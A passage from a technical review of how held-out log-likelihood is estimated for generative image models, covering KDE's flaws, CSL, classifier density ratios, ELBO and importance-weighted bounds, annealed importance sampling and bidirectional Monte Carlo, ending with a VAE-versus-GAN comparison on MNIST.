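Both errors grow quickly with the dimension. For a standard Gaussian with the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a bandwidth of 1 lowers the expected log-likelihood by 76 nats and requires about $10^{106}$ samples. Digits need fewer samples because their pixels vary together, but 10,000 are still far too few. In *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015), a GAN's score on MNIST rose from 225 ± 2 nats with 10,000 samples to 386 with 10 million. The paper's own model, an autoencoder that borrows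 the GAN's training method, rose from 340 ± 2 to 427, so its lead over the GAN shrank from 115 nats to 41. The "± 2" covers only the variation between test images, and the error from having too few samples was at least 40 times larger.

### Why k-means beats real images

On MNIST, a KDE score is almost entirely a measure of distance. The calculation that gave the best $\sigma$ in the previous section also applies to the bandwidth. The best $h$ equals the root-mean-square distance per pixel between the test images and the samples near them, and the score is then

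$$-\frac{D}{2}\left(\log(2\pi h^2)+1\right) - c.$$

The number $c$ lies between zero, if all samples contribute equally to the sum, and $\log N$, if one sample dominates. With 10,000 samples, it is at most 9.2 nats. *Information Theoretic-Learning Auto-Encoder* (2016) reported a score of 300 with a bandwidth of 0.16, or about 41 grey levels, chosen on validation data. The formula gives 315 to 324 nats for that bandwidth, and rounding the bandwidth to two decimals can account for a difference of that size. Bringing the nearby samples 1% closer to the test images adds about 8 nats, whether or not the samples look more like digits.

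Theis and colleagues exploited this with k-means, a clustering algorithm that divides the data into groups and represents each group by its average, the centroid. They fitted 10,000 centroids to the MNIST training images and drew 10,000 samples from the centroids with replacement. They compared the result with published scores and with real training images, used as if a model had generated them:

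| Source of the samples | KDE score on MNIST (nats) |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment-matching network with an autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means centroids | 313 |

The training images are samples from the true distribution, so no model should score higher than they do. By the formula above, the 70-nat advantage of k-means implies that its samples were roughly 9% closer to the test images. The centroids are closer because each one averages several similar digits. Two digits from the same cluster deviate from the cluster's average in different ways, so the squared distance between them is about twice the squared distance from either one to the average. The k-means model can produce only a finite set of slightly blurred images, so its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity.

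Theis and colleagues point out that KDE is an improper scoring rule, because the true distribution can score lower than another one. The problem comes from the smoothing, not the logarithm. KDE takes the logarithm of the smoothed density, so the best generator is one whose distribution matches the data after smoothing. Suppose again that the data follow a standard Gaussian, and that a generator always outputs zero. Validation would choose a bandwidth of 1, which would make the KDE exactly equal to the true density, so a single sample would be enough to get the best possible score. A perfect generator with 10,000 samples scores lower, because its KDE is too wide and noisy.

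A high KDE score is therefore not evidence of a good model. The moment-matching network in the table, the information-theoretic autoencoder (300 nats) and the adversarial autoencoder (340 nats) all scored higher than real digits. Makhzani and colleagues, who proposed the adversarial autoencoder, warned that such measures were "deeply flawed". *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) lists as one drawback that KDE ranks models differently from other measures. *Unpriortized Autoencoder For Image Generation* (2019) still computed a KDE score from 10,000 samples and presented it as a lower bound on the true log-likelihood.

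### Using the model's own noise as the kernel

Many models that generate images from a latent variable $z$ also define a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ over images for each $z$. Bengio and colleagues proposed to use it in place of an arbitrary Gaussian. Their conservative sampling-based log-likelihood (CSL) draws latent values $z_1,\dots,z_N$ from the model and computes

$$\log\hat f(x) = \log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x\mid z_i).$$

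CSL needs no bandwidth and adds no extra smoothing. The average inside the logarithm has expectation $p(x)$, so by Jensen's inequality $\mathbb{E}[\log\hat f(x)]\le\log p(x)$. Unlike a KDE score, CSL is therefore a lower bound in expectation on the model's own log-likelihood, and it converges to that value as $N$ grows. It also has lower variance than a KDE, because one value of $z$ represents all the images that could be drawn from $p(x\mid z)$.

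The proof assumes that the latent values follow the model's distribution. This was difficult to achieve with the models of the time, because they generated samples with a Markov chain, which changes the sample a little at each step and may take a very long time to get from one kind of image to another. Bengio and colleagues tested three such models on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digit images. For comparison, they also gave estimates from annealed importance sampling (AIS), which moves gradually from a distribution that is easy to sample from to the target.

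| Model | CSL, 10,000 samples | CSL, 150,000 samples | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | −446 | −325 | −57 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | −233 | −170 | −64.1 |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | −173 | −132 | −76.5 |

These scores are log-probabilities of black-and-white images, so they cannot be compared with KDE scores on grey pixels, as *GSNs* (2015) warns. Even with 150,000 samples, CSL is 56 to 268 nats lower than AIS, and it ranks the three models in the opposite order. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to Markov chains that move slowly between digits. The chains are slowest in well-trained models, they argue, because large regions of tiny probability separate the digits.

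In *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014) objected that an error of tens of nats is too large when competing models often differ by about one. They also criticised AIS because it can overestimate the log-likelihood of models like these by tens of nats without warning. But an error of that size would not explain the 268 nats for the deep belief network.

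CSL did succeed on a restricted Boltzmann machine with five hidden units, where it gave a log-likelihood of −180.71 from 30,000 samples, compared with the exact value of −180.24. Five on-off units have only 32 possible states, so the samples could easily cover them all.

Bengio and colleagues also tried starting the Markov chain at the test image, so that some latent values were certain to fit it. With ten chains per image, each run for a single step, this version ranked 12 restricted Boltzmann machines correctly. However, the latent values no longer come from the model's own distribution, so the original method's guarantee is lost and the estimates tend to be too high.

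For a VAE, $p(x\mid z)$ is part of the model and latent values are easy to draw, so CSL needs no Markov chain. A GAN has no such distribution unless we add noise to its output. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, CSL is the same formula as KDE with $h=\sigma$. The bias disappears if we accept the noisy model $p_\sigma$ as the one we are scoring, but the variance remains because almost every random $z$ produces an image unlike the test image and so contributes practically zero to the sum.

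### Density ratios from a classifier

To compare two models, we need only the ratio of their densities, and a classifier can estimate a ratio without estimating either density. Train it to tell equal numbers of samples from $p$ and $q$ apart. The ideal classifier gives the probability $D(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ that $x$ came from $p$, so its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

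If $p$ and $q$ are two generators, the classifier's average log-odds on held-out real images estimates the difference between their held-out log-likelihoods. If $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ is a generator, the same average estimates the KL divergence, which differs from the generator's negative log-likelihood only by the unknown entropy of the data. GAN training already produces a classifier for this second case, the discriminator.

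The method fails when the two sets of samples barely overlap. Suppose real data follow $N(5,1)$ and generated data follow $N(-5,1)$. The true log-ratio at $x$ is $10x$, and its average over real data, the KL divergence, is 50 nats. With 10,000 samples of each kind, almost certainly every real point is positive and every generated point is negative. Classifiers with log-odds $2x$ and $20x$ then both label every sample correctly. Both have an average loss below 0.001 nats, but their estimates of the KL divergence are 10 and 100 nats. Further training only makes the slope steeper, because a steeper slope always reduces the loss on separated data. The problem is worse for a GAN without added noise, because the true KL divergence is generally infinite.

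Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, call this problem by its usual name, the density chasm. The common remedy is to build a series of intermediate distributions between $p$ and $q$, for instance by blending pairs of samples. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so their ratios are easier to learn, and their log-ratios add up to the log-ratio between $p$ and $q$. But when we compare two generators, we evaluate these ratios on real images, which may lie far from every distribution in the series. Amalanshu and colleagues therefore route the series through the real data as well, so that the estimator is trained on such points. Apart from a few failures, this reduced the average error in most of their tests.

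Those tests were much easier than scoring image generators. The test based on MNIST used 14-dimensional codes from a VAE instead of pixels, and the typical KL divergence between the two distributions ranged from 0.8 to 18 nats. Image models often differ by hundreds of nats in pixel space.

de Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Density Approximation for Neural Implicit Samplers Using a Bernstein-Based Convex Divergence*, use ranks instead of a classifier. In one dimension, take $K$ real values and one generated value, and count how many of the real values lie below it. If the two distributions agree, every count from 0 to $K$ is equally likely. Their training method pushes the counts towards this uniform pattern, and the remaining deviations give the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the density ratio. The resulting density estimates were much better than KDE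 for distributions with heavy tails. For a Cauchy distribution, the largest error in the cumulative probability was 0.018, against 0.201 for KDE, although KDE did slightly better on a Gaussian.

For multidimensional data, de Frutos and colleagues project the points onto random directions and average the one-dimensional density estimates. This average is not a probability density, because each term is constant in every direction perpendicular to its projection and so has an infinite integral over the whole space. At the centre of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the formula would give 0.40, while the true density is 0.16. The average may still show where the data are concentrated, but its logarithm is not a log-likelihood. De Frutos and colleagues judged their MNIST generators by measures of sample quality and variety instead.

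A more basic limit is that no method can reliably tell from samples alone whether a generator's log-likelihood is finite. Take a generator $Q$ with a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and a second generator that copies $Q$ except that once in a million times it outputs a draw from the data distribution. A set of 10,000 samples from the second generator has a 99% chance of containing no such draw, in which case any estimator based on the samples treats the two generators alike. But the second generator's density is everywhere at least a millionth of the true density, so its log-likelihood is at most $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, below the best possible. Amalanshu and colleagues prove a related limit for confidence intervals. If an interval for the difference between two generators must be valid for any pair of generators, then with high probability its width is at least the sum of their KL divergences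 from the data, divided by the number of samples. Real generators are smoother than those in this example, but an estimator must either make an assumption such as smoothness or use the network itself, for instance to search for latent inputs that could have produced a given test image.

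## How is the likelihood estimated by averaging over latent variables?

The likelihood of a VAE, or of a GAN with Gaussian noise added to its output, is an average over all latent inputs:

$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The simplest estimate, which CSL uses, averages $p(x\mid z)$ over samples of $z$ drawn from the prior $p(z)$. Wu and colleagues call it likelihood weighting, and with Gaussian noise it is the same as KDE.

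A model with one latent and one data dimension shows what goes wrong. Let $z$ follow $N(0,1)$ and let $x$ be $z$ plus Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$. Then $x$ follows $N(0,1.01)$, and the exact log-likelihood of $x=2$ is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\times1.01)-4/2.02=-2.904$ nats. Only values of $z$ near 2 make $x=2$ plausible, and only about 1 prior draw in 92 lands within 0.1 of 2. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of $p(x)$ has a relative standard error of 22%, which is tolerable in this one-dimensional case.

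With 50 independent copies of this model, all with $x=2$, the chance that a draw lands within 0.1 of $x$ in every coordinate is 1 in $92^{50}$, or about 1 in $10^{98}$. An observation of 2 in all 50 coordinates would be unusual, but even for a typical observation from the model the chance is only about 1 in $10^{66}$, which is too small for any computer to make up for by drawing more samples.

### Why these estimates are rarely too high

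Let $R$ be any non-negative, unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[R]=p(x)$. Prior sampling gives one such estimate. Jensen's inequality implies that $\mathbb{E}[\log R]\le\log p(x)$ for any such $R$, by the same argument that made CSL a lower bound.

Markov's inequality also limits how often a single estimate can be far too high. A non-negative quantity reaches $a$ times its mean with probability at most $1/a$. Setting $a=e^b$ gives

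$$\Pr\left(\log R\ge\log p(x)+b\right)\le e^{-b}.$$

So the probability of overestimating by 5 nats or more is at most 1 in 148. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, call an estimate with both properties a stochastic lower bound. There is no similar limit on underestimates. In the 50-dimensional example, almost every run would return a value far too low, and the average over runs would be right only because of extremely rare runs that return enormous values.

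The guarantee is stronger for a whole test set. If the runs for different images are independent, the product of the estimates is an unbiased estimate of the product of the likelihoods, so the same inequality holds for the total log-likelihood. For 1,000 images, an average that is too high by 0.01 nats means a total that is too high by 10 nats, and the chance of an error at least that large is at most $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000.

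The higher of two such estimates for the same model and images is therefore almost certainly the more accurate. Comparing estimates for two different models is less reliable, because the estimate may be further below the true value for one model than for the other.

### The ELBO

To waste fewer draws, we can sample $z$ from a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ that concentrates on inputs likely to have produced $x$, and correct for the change. This is importance sampling. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral gives

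$$p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[w(z)\right],\qquad w(z)=\frac{p(z)\,p(x\mid z)}{q(z\mid x)}.$$

The best choice of $q$ is the posterior $p(z\mid x)$, the distribution of $z$ given $x$. By Bayes' rule, $w(z)$ then equals $p(x)$ for every $z$, so the estimate has zero variance, as *Classical methods for modern applications* (2026) notes. But computing the posterior density requires $p(x)$, the quantity we are trying to find. A VAE's encoder approximates the posterior.

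A single weight $w(z)$ is an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, so its expected logarithm is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. This is the ELBO:

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log w(z)\right]=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The expectation on the right measures how well the decoder reconstructs $x$ from the encoder's samples, and the KL term charges for how far those samples depart from the prior. To find the size of the error, replace $p(z)p(x\mid z)$ with $p(x)p(z\mid x)$ in the weight. The ELBO becomes

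$$\log p(x)-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\right),$$

so it falls short by exactly the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the posterior.

In the one-dimensional example, the posterior for $x=2$ is a Gaussian with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.0995. Suppose an encoder outputs a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation, but its mean is off by one standard deviation. The KL divergence is then 0.5 nats, so the ELBO is −3.404 instead of −2.904. If the encoder makes the same error in each of 50 dimensions, the ELBO is 25 nats below the log-likelihood.

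### Averaging many weighted samples

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, tightened the bound by averaging $k$ weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(z_i)\right].$$

With $k=1$ this is the ELBO. Adding samples never loosens the bound. Leaving out each of $k+1$ weights in turn gives $k+1$ smaller averages, and the mean of these equals the average of all the weights. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the full average is at least the mean of the logarithms of the smaller averages. Taking expectations gives $\mathcal{L}_{k+1}\ge\mathcal{L}_k$.

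*Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) gives a general reason why averaging tightens the bound. Any bound of the form $\mathbb{E}[\log R]$, where $R$ is an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, falls below $\log p(x)$ by $\mathbb{E}[\log(p(x)/R)]$. This gap is large when $R$ is often close to zero, and averaging makes values near zero rarer.

For the encoder that is off by one standard deviation in one dimension, 100 samples reduce the shortfall from 0.5 nats to less than 0.01. In the 50-dimensional version, the shortfall would still be about 7 nats with 5,000 samples, the number that *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) used to evaluate its VAEs. Eliminating it would take at least tens of billions of samples, because the encoder almost never samples the region where most of the posterior lies.

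Burda and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the average does not suffer from the high variance that importance sampling is notorious for. This is convenient for training, but it also means that repeated runs can agree closely while all being several nats too low. Burda and colleagues also prove that $\mathcal{L}_k$ converges to $\log p(x)$ if the weights are bounded, a condition that can fail when the encoder's distribution is narrower than the posterior.

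### Encoders on held-out images

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) splits the ELBO's shortfall into two parts. The approximation gap remains even when we choose the best $q$ for each image from the permitted family, usually Gaussians with independent coordinates. The amortisation gap is the extra shortfall from using one encoder network for all images instead of optimising $q$ for each one.

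The amortisation gap can be larger on held-out images, because training fits the encoder only to the training images. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) treats this as a separate form of overfitting, which can occur alongside overfitting by the generative model. According to *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023), the encoder tends to overfit more readily than the decoder.

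The difference between a VAE's training and test ELBO therefore depends on how well both the density and the encoder generalise. Suppose the true average log-likelihood is −90 nats on both sets, but the encoder's KL divergence from the posterior is 2 nats on training images and 8 on test images. The ELBOs are then −92 and −98. This 6-nat difference comes entirely from the encoder, but it could be mistaken for a generalisation gap in the density.

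One way to tighten the bound is to keep the decoder fixed and optimise $q$ for each test image by gradient ascent on the ELBO. This isn't training on the test set, because the model doesn't change and the ELBO is a lower bound on its log-likelihood for every $q$. Optimising $q$ this way removes the amortisation gap but leaves the approximation gap. It doesn't help with a GAN's generator unless someone builds an encoder or fits a $q$ for it from scratch.

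### Annealed importance sampling

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaced the single jump from prior to posterior with many small steps. The physicist Christopher Jarzynski had independently described essentially the same method for estimating free energies. Choose numbers $0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_T=1$ and define the intermediate densities

$$f_t(z)=p(z)\,p(x\mid z)^{\beta_t},$$

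which need not integrate to one. At $\beta=0$ this is the prior, and at $\beta=1$ it is proportional to the posterior. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) then works as follows:

1. Draw $z_0$ from the prior and set the weight $w$ to 1.
2. For $t=1,\dots,T$, multiply $w$ by $f_t(z_{t-1})/f_{t-1}(z_{t-1})$, which equals $p(x\mid z_{t-1})^{\beta_t-\beta_{t-1}}$. Then move $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$ with a Markov chain step that leaves the distribution proportional to $f_t$ unchanged.
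3. Repeat the whole run $K$ times, average the final weights and take the logarithm.

With $T=1$, this is prior sampling again.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$. Neal proved this by treating the whole chain of states as one large importance sample, but it can also be proved by showing by induction that, after every stage $t$, $\mathbb{E}[w\,h(z)]=\int f_t(z)h(z)\,dz$ for any function $h$. This holds at the start because $z_0$ comes from the prior and $w=1$. At each later stage, multiplying the weight by $f_t/f_{t-1}$ turns an integral over $f_{t-1}$ into one over $f_t$. The Markov step doesn't change the integral, because it preserves the distribution proportional to $f_t$. Setting $h=1$ at the last stage gives $\mathbb{E}[w]=\int p(z)p(x\mid z)\,dz=p(x)$.

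The proof does not require the chain to converge. A chain that hardly moves still gives an unbiased estimate, but its variance may be so large that nearly every run produces a value that is far too low.

In the one-dimensional example, every intermediate distribution is a Gaussian with mean $200\beta/(1+100\beta)$ and variance $1/(1+100\beta)$. Assume that each Markov step produces a fresh draw from the current Gaussian, and space the steps so that $1+100\beta$ grows by the same factor each time. A run with five steps then goes like this:

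| Step | β before | β after | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Expected change in log w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 | 1 | −3.771 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 1.21 | 0.63 | −1.911 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 1.68 | 0.40 | −1.104 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.391 | 1.87 | 0.25 | −0.614 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.16 | +0.008 |

The expected log-weight is −7.39 nats, compared with −248.6 for a single draw from the prior. It rises to −3.052 with 100 steps and −2.919 with 1,000, while the exact value is −2.904. Averaging the weights of 16 runs of 100 steps would reduce the shortfall from 0.148 nats to about 0.01.

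The spacing of the steps in $\beta$ matters. With 100 equal steps, the expected log-weight is only −4.48. The average of $\log p(x\mid z)$ rises from −248.6 at $\beta=0$ to 0.9 at $\beta=1$, and nearly all of that rise happens near $\beta=0$, where equal steps are too coarse.

AIS has little advantage over prior sampling in one dimension, but its advantage is huge in 50 dimensions. The log-weights of independent dimensions add up, so 50 independent copies of the example multiply the expected shortfall by 50. With 1,000 AIS steps, the total expected shortfall is 0.7 nats, while prior sampling would need an infeasible number of draws for the same task.

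With real generators, we cannot draw independent samples directly from the intermediate distributions, so Wu and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the gradient of the log-density to propose long moves that are still likely to be accepted. They ran 16 chains per image with 10,000 intermediate distributions. Each move took 10 gradient steps, and they tuned the step size so that about 65% of moves were accepted. Posteriors with several separate peaks are hard to sample because the chain can rarely cross between peaks as $\beta$ grows, so it has to divide its time correctly between them while $\beta$ is small.

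With an encoder, AIS can start from $q(z\mid x)$ instead of the prior, using intermediate densities $q(z\mid x)^{1-\beta}\left(p(z)p(x\mid z)\right)^{\beta}$. Wu and colleagues found that this gave about the same estimate with a tenth as many intermediate distributions. *Learning Deep Generative Models with Annealed Importance Sampling* (Ding and Freedman, 2019) used the same starting point to train VAEs. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, its largest model reached −101.64 nats, compared with −102.40 for one trained with the importance-weighted bound and the same amount of computation.

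### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

AIS gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood but doesn't show how far the bound is below the true value. An upper bound would limit the possible gap, but Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams explain that good upper bounds are harder to find. A lower bound only requires finding some latent inputs that explain the image well, while an upper bound requires ruling out any others that the search might have missed.

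Bidirectional Monte Carlo (BDMC) also runs AIS backwards. The reverse run starts from an exact posterior sample and lowers $\beta$ from 1 to 0, dividing by the likelihood factors instead of multiplying. The induction above applies with the prior and posterior swapped, so the average weight is an unbiased estimate of $1/p(x)$. Its logarithm is a stochastic lower bound on $-\log p(x)$, and changing the sign gives a stochastic upper bound on $\log p(x)$.

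For the one-dimensional example, the expected bounds from single runs in each direction are:

| Steps | Forward run (lower bound) | Reverse run (upper bound) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −248.62 | 0.87 | 249.49 |
| 10 | −4.690 | −1.713 | 2.977 |
| 100 | −3.052 | −2.762 | 0.289 |
| 1,000 | −2.919 | −2.890 | 0.029 |

With one step, the reverse run is the harmonic mean estimator, an old method that statisticians have criticised as unstable. As the number of steps grows, the two bounds converge, so the true value must be close to both.

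The starting point must be an exact posterior sample. If it comes from an approximate sampler that missed an important peak, the result may be below the true value, so it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Nobody knows how to draw an exact sample efficiently for a real image, but simulating an image also produces an exact sample. To simulate an image, we draw $z$ from the prior and then $x$ from $p(x\mid z)$. The pair has joint density $p(z)p(x\mid z) = p(x)p(z\mid x)$, so it has the same distribution as if we had drawn $x$ first and then $z$ from its posterior. The $z$ that generated the image is therefore an exact posterior sample.

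### From simulated images to real ones

BDMC's guarantee holds only for images drawn from the model. Applying the result to a held-out test set requires assuming that AIS is at least as accurate on real images as on simulated ones. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams say there is no rigorous guarantee of this.

As a check, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) recommend, in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, running forward AIS with increasing numbers of steps on both real and simulated data and comparing the curves. For a Bayesian regression on a real health dataset, the two curves levelled off at different values but at about the same rate. They call the check heuristic and would prefer a stronger one. They also prove that the expected gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the distribution of AIS's final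 samples and the true posterior. In a small test with four regions separated by a barrier, where they could compute everything exactly, the gap was 1.18 nats and the true sum was 1.09.

The estimate can still be wrong when the curves match. If the posterior for a real image has a peak that the chains practically never reach, the forward estimate levels off just as it would if they had reached it. Missing a peak with 99% of the posterior probability would make the estimate 4.6 nats too low, and the error grows without limit as the missed share approaches 100%.

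For GANs, simulated images may be a poor check on how well AIS works on real ones. Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019), in *Out-of-Sample Testing for GANs*, searched for the latent input whose output best matched each CIFAR-10 test image. Almost all the inputs they found were much further from the origin than draws from the prior, whereas simulated images always come from ordinary draws. The posterior for a real image balances closeness to the image against prior probability, so it may lie in a region that the simulated images don't cover. This is a reason to check the curves on the actual test images, and to treat a small BDMC gap as evidence about AIS in general rather than as an error bar on the test score.

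### Bounds designed for GANs

*Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (Balaji, Hassani et al., 2019) derived an ELBO for one family of GANs, which use optimal transport. Training matches real images with generated ones so that the average loss $\ell$ between matched images is as small as possible, then adjusts the generator to reduce that loss. The entropic version adds a reward, with weight $\lambda$, for spreading each real image's match over many generated images. This spread-out matching defines a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over latent inputs, which can serve as an encoder.

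For the observation model they take $p(x\mid z)$ proportional to $\exp(-\ell(x,G(z))/\lambda)$. With a standard Gaussian prior, the ELBO becomes

$$\log p(x)\ge-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ell(x,G(z))\right]+H(q)-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\tfrac12\|z\|^2\right]+\text{constants},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. An image scores well if the generator can come close to it, from many different inputs that are probable under the prior.

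The bound requires a loss that depends only on the difference between the two images, so that the noise has the same normalising constant everywhere. Balaji and colleagues compute $q$ from the GAN's discriminators, and their formula is correct only if the discriminators are optimal. Otherwise $q$ may not integrate to one, and the inequality is no longer guaranteed. They therefore trained the discriminators for 100 extra steps before each measurement on MNIST. If different latent inputs can produce the same image, there are several possible choices of $q$, and the one they use may not give the tightest bound.

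The bound also applies to the noisy model rather than to the GAN itself. Balaji and colleagues object that the Gaussian observation model used by Wu and colleagues may be unsuitable in high dimensions. But if $\ell$ is half the squared distance, Balaji and colleagues use the same Gaussian, with $\sigma^2=\lambda$. Their $\lambda$ is a training setting, whereas Wu and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on validation images.

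In tests with nonlinear generators on data from known Gaussian distributions, the bound was 1.6 nats below the data's exact log-likelihood under the true distribution in 5 dimensions and 14.1 nats below it in 64. These differences include the generator's misfit, because the bound is compared with the true density instead of the model's. The bound is therefore closer than this to the model's log-likelihood, at least in these simple cases.

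EvalGAN, a method by Sánchez-Martín and colleagues, replaces the likelihood of the test image with two separate scores. They argue that a fixed $\sigma$ mixes up how closely the generator can reproduce an image with how often it produces something like that reproduction. EvalGAN first searches for the best reconstruction among latent inputs whose squared length is at most the number of latent dimensions, and reports the reconstruction error. It then estimates the probability that a random latent input gives nearly the same image as the reconstruction, rather than as the test image.

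With hundreds of latent dimensions, that probability is far too small to estimate by counting prior draws. EvalGAN instead adds Gaussian noise of scale $s$ to the reconstruction's latent input and counts how many of $N$ perturbed inputs produce an image within a threshold of the reconstruction. If the count is $N_c$ and there are $d$ latent dimensions, the score is

$$\log\frac{N_c}{N}+d\log s,$$

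up to an unknown constant. It measures the volume of latent inputs that lead to almost the same picture. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the threshold corresponded to a typical error of about 2.6 grey levels per pixel, while the reconstructions themselves were about 14 grey levels from the real images. The estimated probabilities for some pairs of test images differed by a factor of more than $10^{150}$, with simple textures and plain backgrounds strongly favoured.

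This score is an approximation, not a bound, and it changes with the threshold and the choice of distance. It treats all the reconstructions' latent inputs as equally probable under the prior, which is reasonable only because the length constraint pushes most of them to the same distance from the origin. The missing constant depends on the prior, so the scores are not comparable between GANs with different numbers of latent dimensions. EvalGAN can show which kinds of image a generator underrepresents, but its output cannot replace held-out log-likelihood in a comparison with a VAE.

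### What the estimates cost

| Method | Work per test image |
|---|---|
| Prior sampling or KDE | $N$ comparisons with generated images, which all test images can share |
| ELBO | One encoder pass and one or a few decoder passes |
| Importance-weighted bound | One encoder pass and $k$ decoder passes |
| AIS | $K\times T\times L$ decoder passes with gradients, for $K$ runs, $T$ steps and $L$ gradient steps per move |
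| BDMC | About twice the cost of AIS, on simulated images only |

With the settings of Wu and colleagues, AIS needs $16\times10{,}000\times10$, or 1.6 million, gradient evaluations per image. They scored 1,000 test images per model, and used 1 million samples for KDE and 200,000 for the importance-weighted bound so that all the methods took similar time. For the same computing time, the higher estimate is the better one, and the errors they measured on trained models are large enough to affect the comparison of GANs with VAEs. Huang and colleagues also reuse the intermediate distributions from AIS to compute compression curves.

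Ding and Freedman compared AIS with importance sampling on a simpler problem, a Gaussian posterior with two correlated variables and a proposal in which they were independent. They gave both methods the same amount of computation, which is fairer than giving them the same number of samples because one AIS sample takes $T\times L$ times as much computation. AIS approximated the posterior better.

*Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (2025) proves the first bound on the computation AIS needs to reach a given accuracy in a finite number of steps. The proof does not assume that the target is log-concave, which would rule out separate peaks, so the result is more relevant to neural generators, whose posteriors can have many peaks. However, using the bound to choose the number of steps for a particular generator would require constants that are hard to obtain.

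*Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) replaces the Markov chain with a normalising flow, trained at one value of $\beta$ after another, with the spacing chosen during training. The final flow can serve as the proposal for ordinary importance sampling. Alternatively, the flows from all the stages can be combined through the identity

$$\log p(x)=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]d\beta,$$

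where the expectation is over the intermediate distribution at $\beta$. This is called thermodynamic integration. In the one-dimensional example, the integral gives exactly −2.904. The paper applies the method to estimating the parameters of scientific models, where a single dataset justifies training a series of flows. Scoring a test set of images this way would mean training such a series for every image, or one set of flows that takes the image as an input and could then overfit like any other encoder.

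## Do VAEs beat GANs on held-out likelihood, and does the estimator change the answer?

With the same decoder network and the same Gaussian noise, VAEs score higher than GANs on held-out MNIST digits, whichever estimator we use. The estimator changes the margin, which is 364 to 377 nats by AIS but only 51 to 149 by KDE. It can also change which of two models scores higher, especially when we score one with a good estimator and the other with a poor one.

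### Six models on MNIST

Wu and colleagues trained two decoder networks, each as a VAE, as a GAN and as a generative moment matching network (GMMN). GMMN training uses no discriminator and instead adjusts the generator until the statistics of its samples match those of the data. The small decoder turns 10 latent inputs into 784 pixels through hidden layers of 64, 256, 256 and 1,024 units. The large one takes 50 latent inputs and has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The six resulting models are named by training method and number of latent inputs, from VAE-10 to GMMN-50.

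The six models were trained on 50,000 dequantised digits, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Each used spherical Gaussian noise, with the same fixed σ for every pixel. Wu and colleagues ran AIS on 1,000 test images and 100 training images, using 16 chains per image and 10,000 intermediate distributions. They measured the BDMC gap on 1,000 images simulated from each model.

| Model | AIS, test | AIS, training | BDMC gap | KDE, test | Importance-weighted bound, test |
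|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991.4 ± 6.5 | 1,272.6 ± 6.8 | 1.5 | 351.2 | 826.3 |
| GAN-50 | 627.3 ± 8.8 | 620.5 ± 31.0 | 10.0 | 300.3 | – |
| GMMN-50 | 593.5 ± 8.6 | 571.8 ± 30.9 | 1.1 | 277.2 | – |
| VAE-10 | 705.4 ± 7.4 | 780.2 ± 19.1 | 0.8 | 408.7 | 486.5 |
| GAN-10 | 328.8 ± 5.5 | 318.9 ± 22.5 | 0.9 | 259.7 | – |
| GMMN-10 | 346.7 ± 5.9 | 345.2 ± 19.9 | 0.6 | 262.7 | – |

All figures are in nats per image, and the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. The VAE's log-likelihood, as estimated by AIS, is 364 nats higher than the GAN's with the large decoder and 377 nats higher with the small one. VAE-10 scores 78 nats higher than GAN-50, despite its much smaller decoder. Wu and colleagues expected the VAEs to score higher because VAEs, unlike GANs, are trained on a lower bound on log-likelihood, but the size of the gap surprised them.

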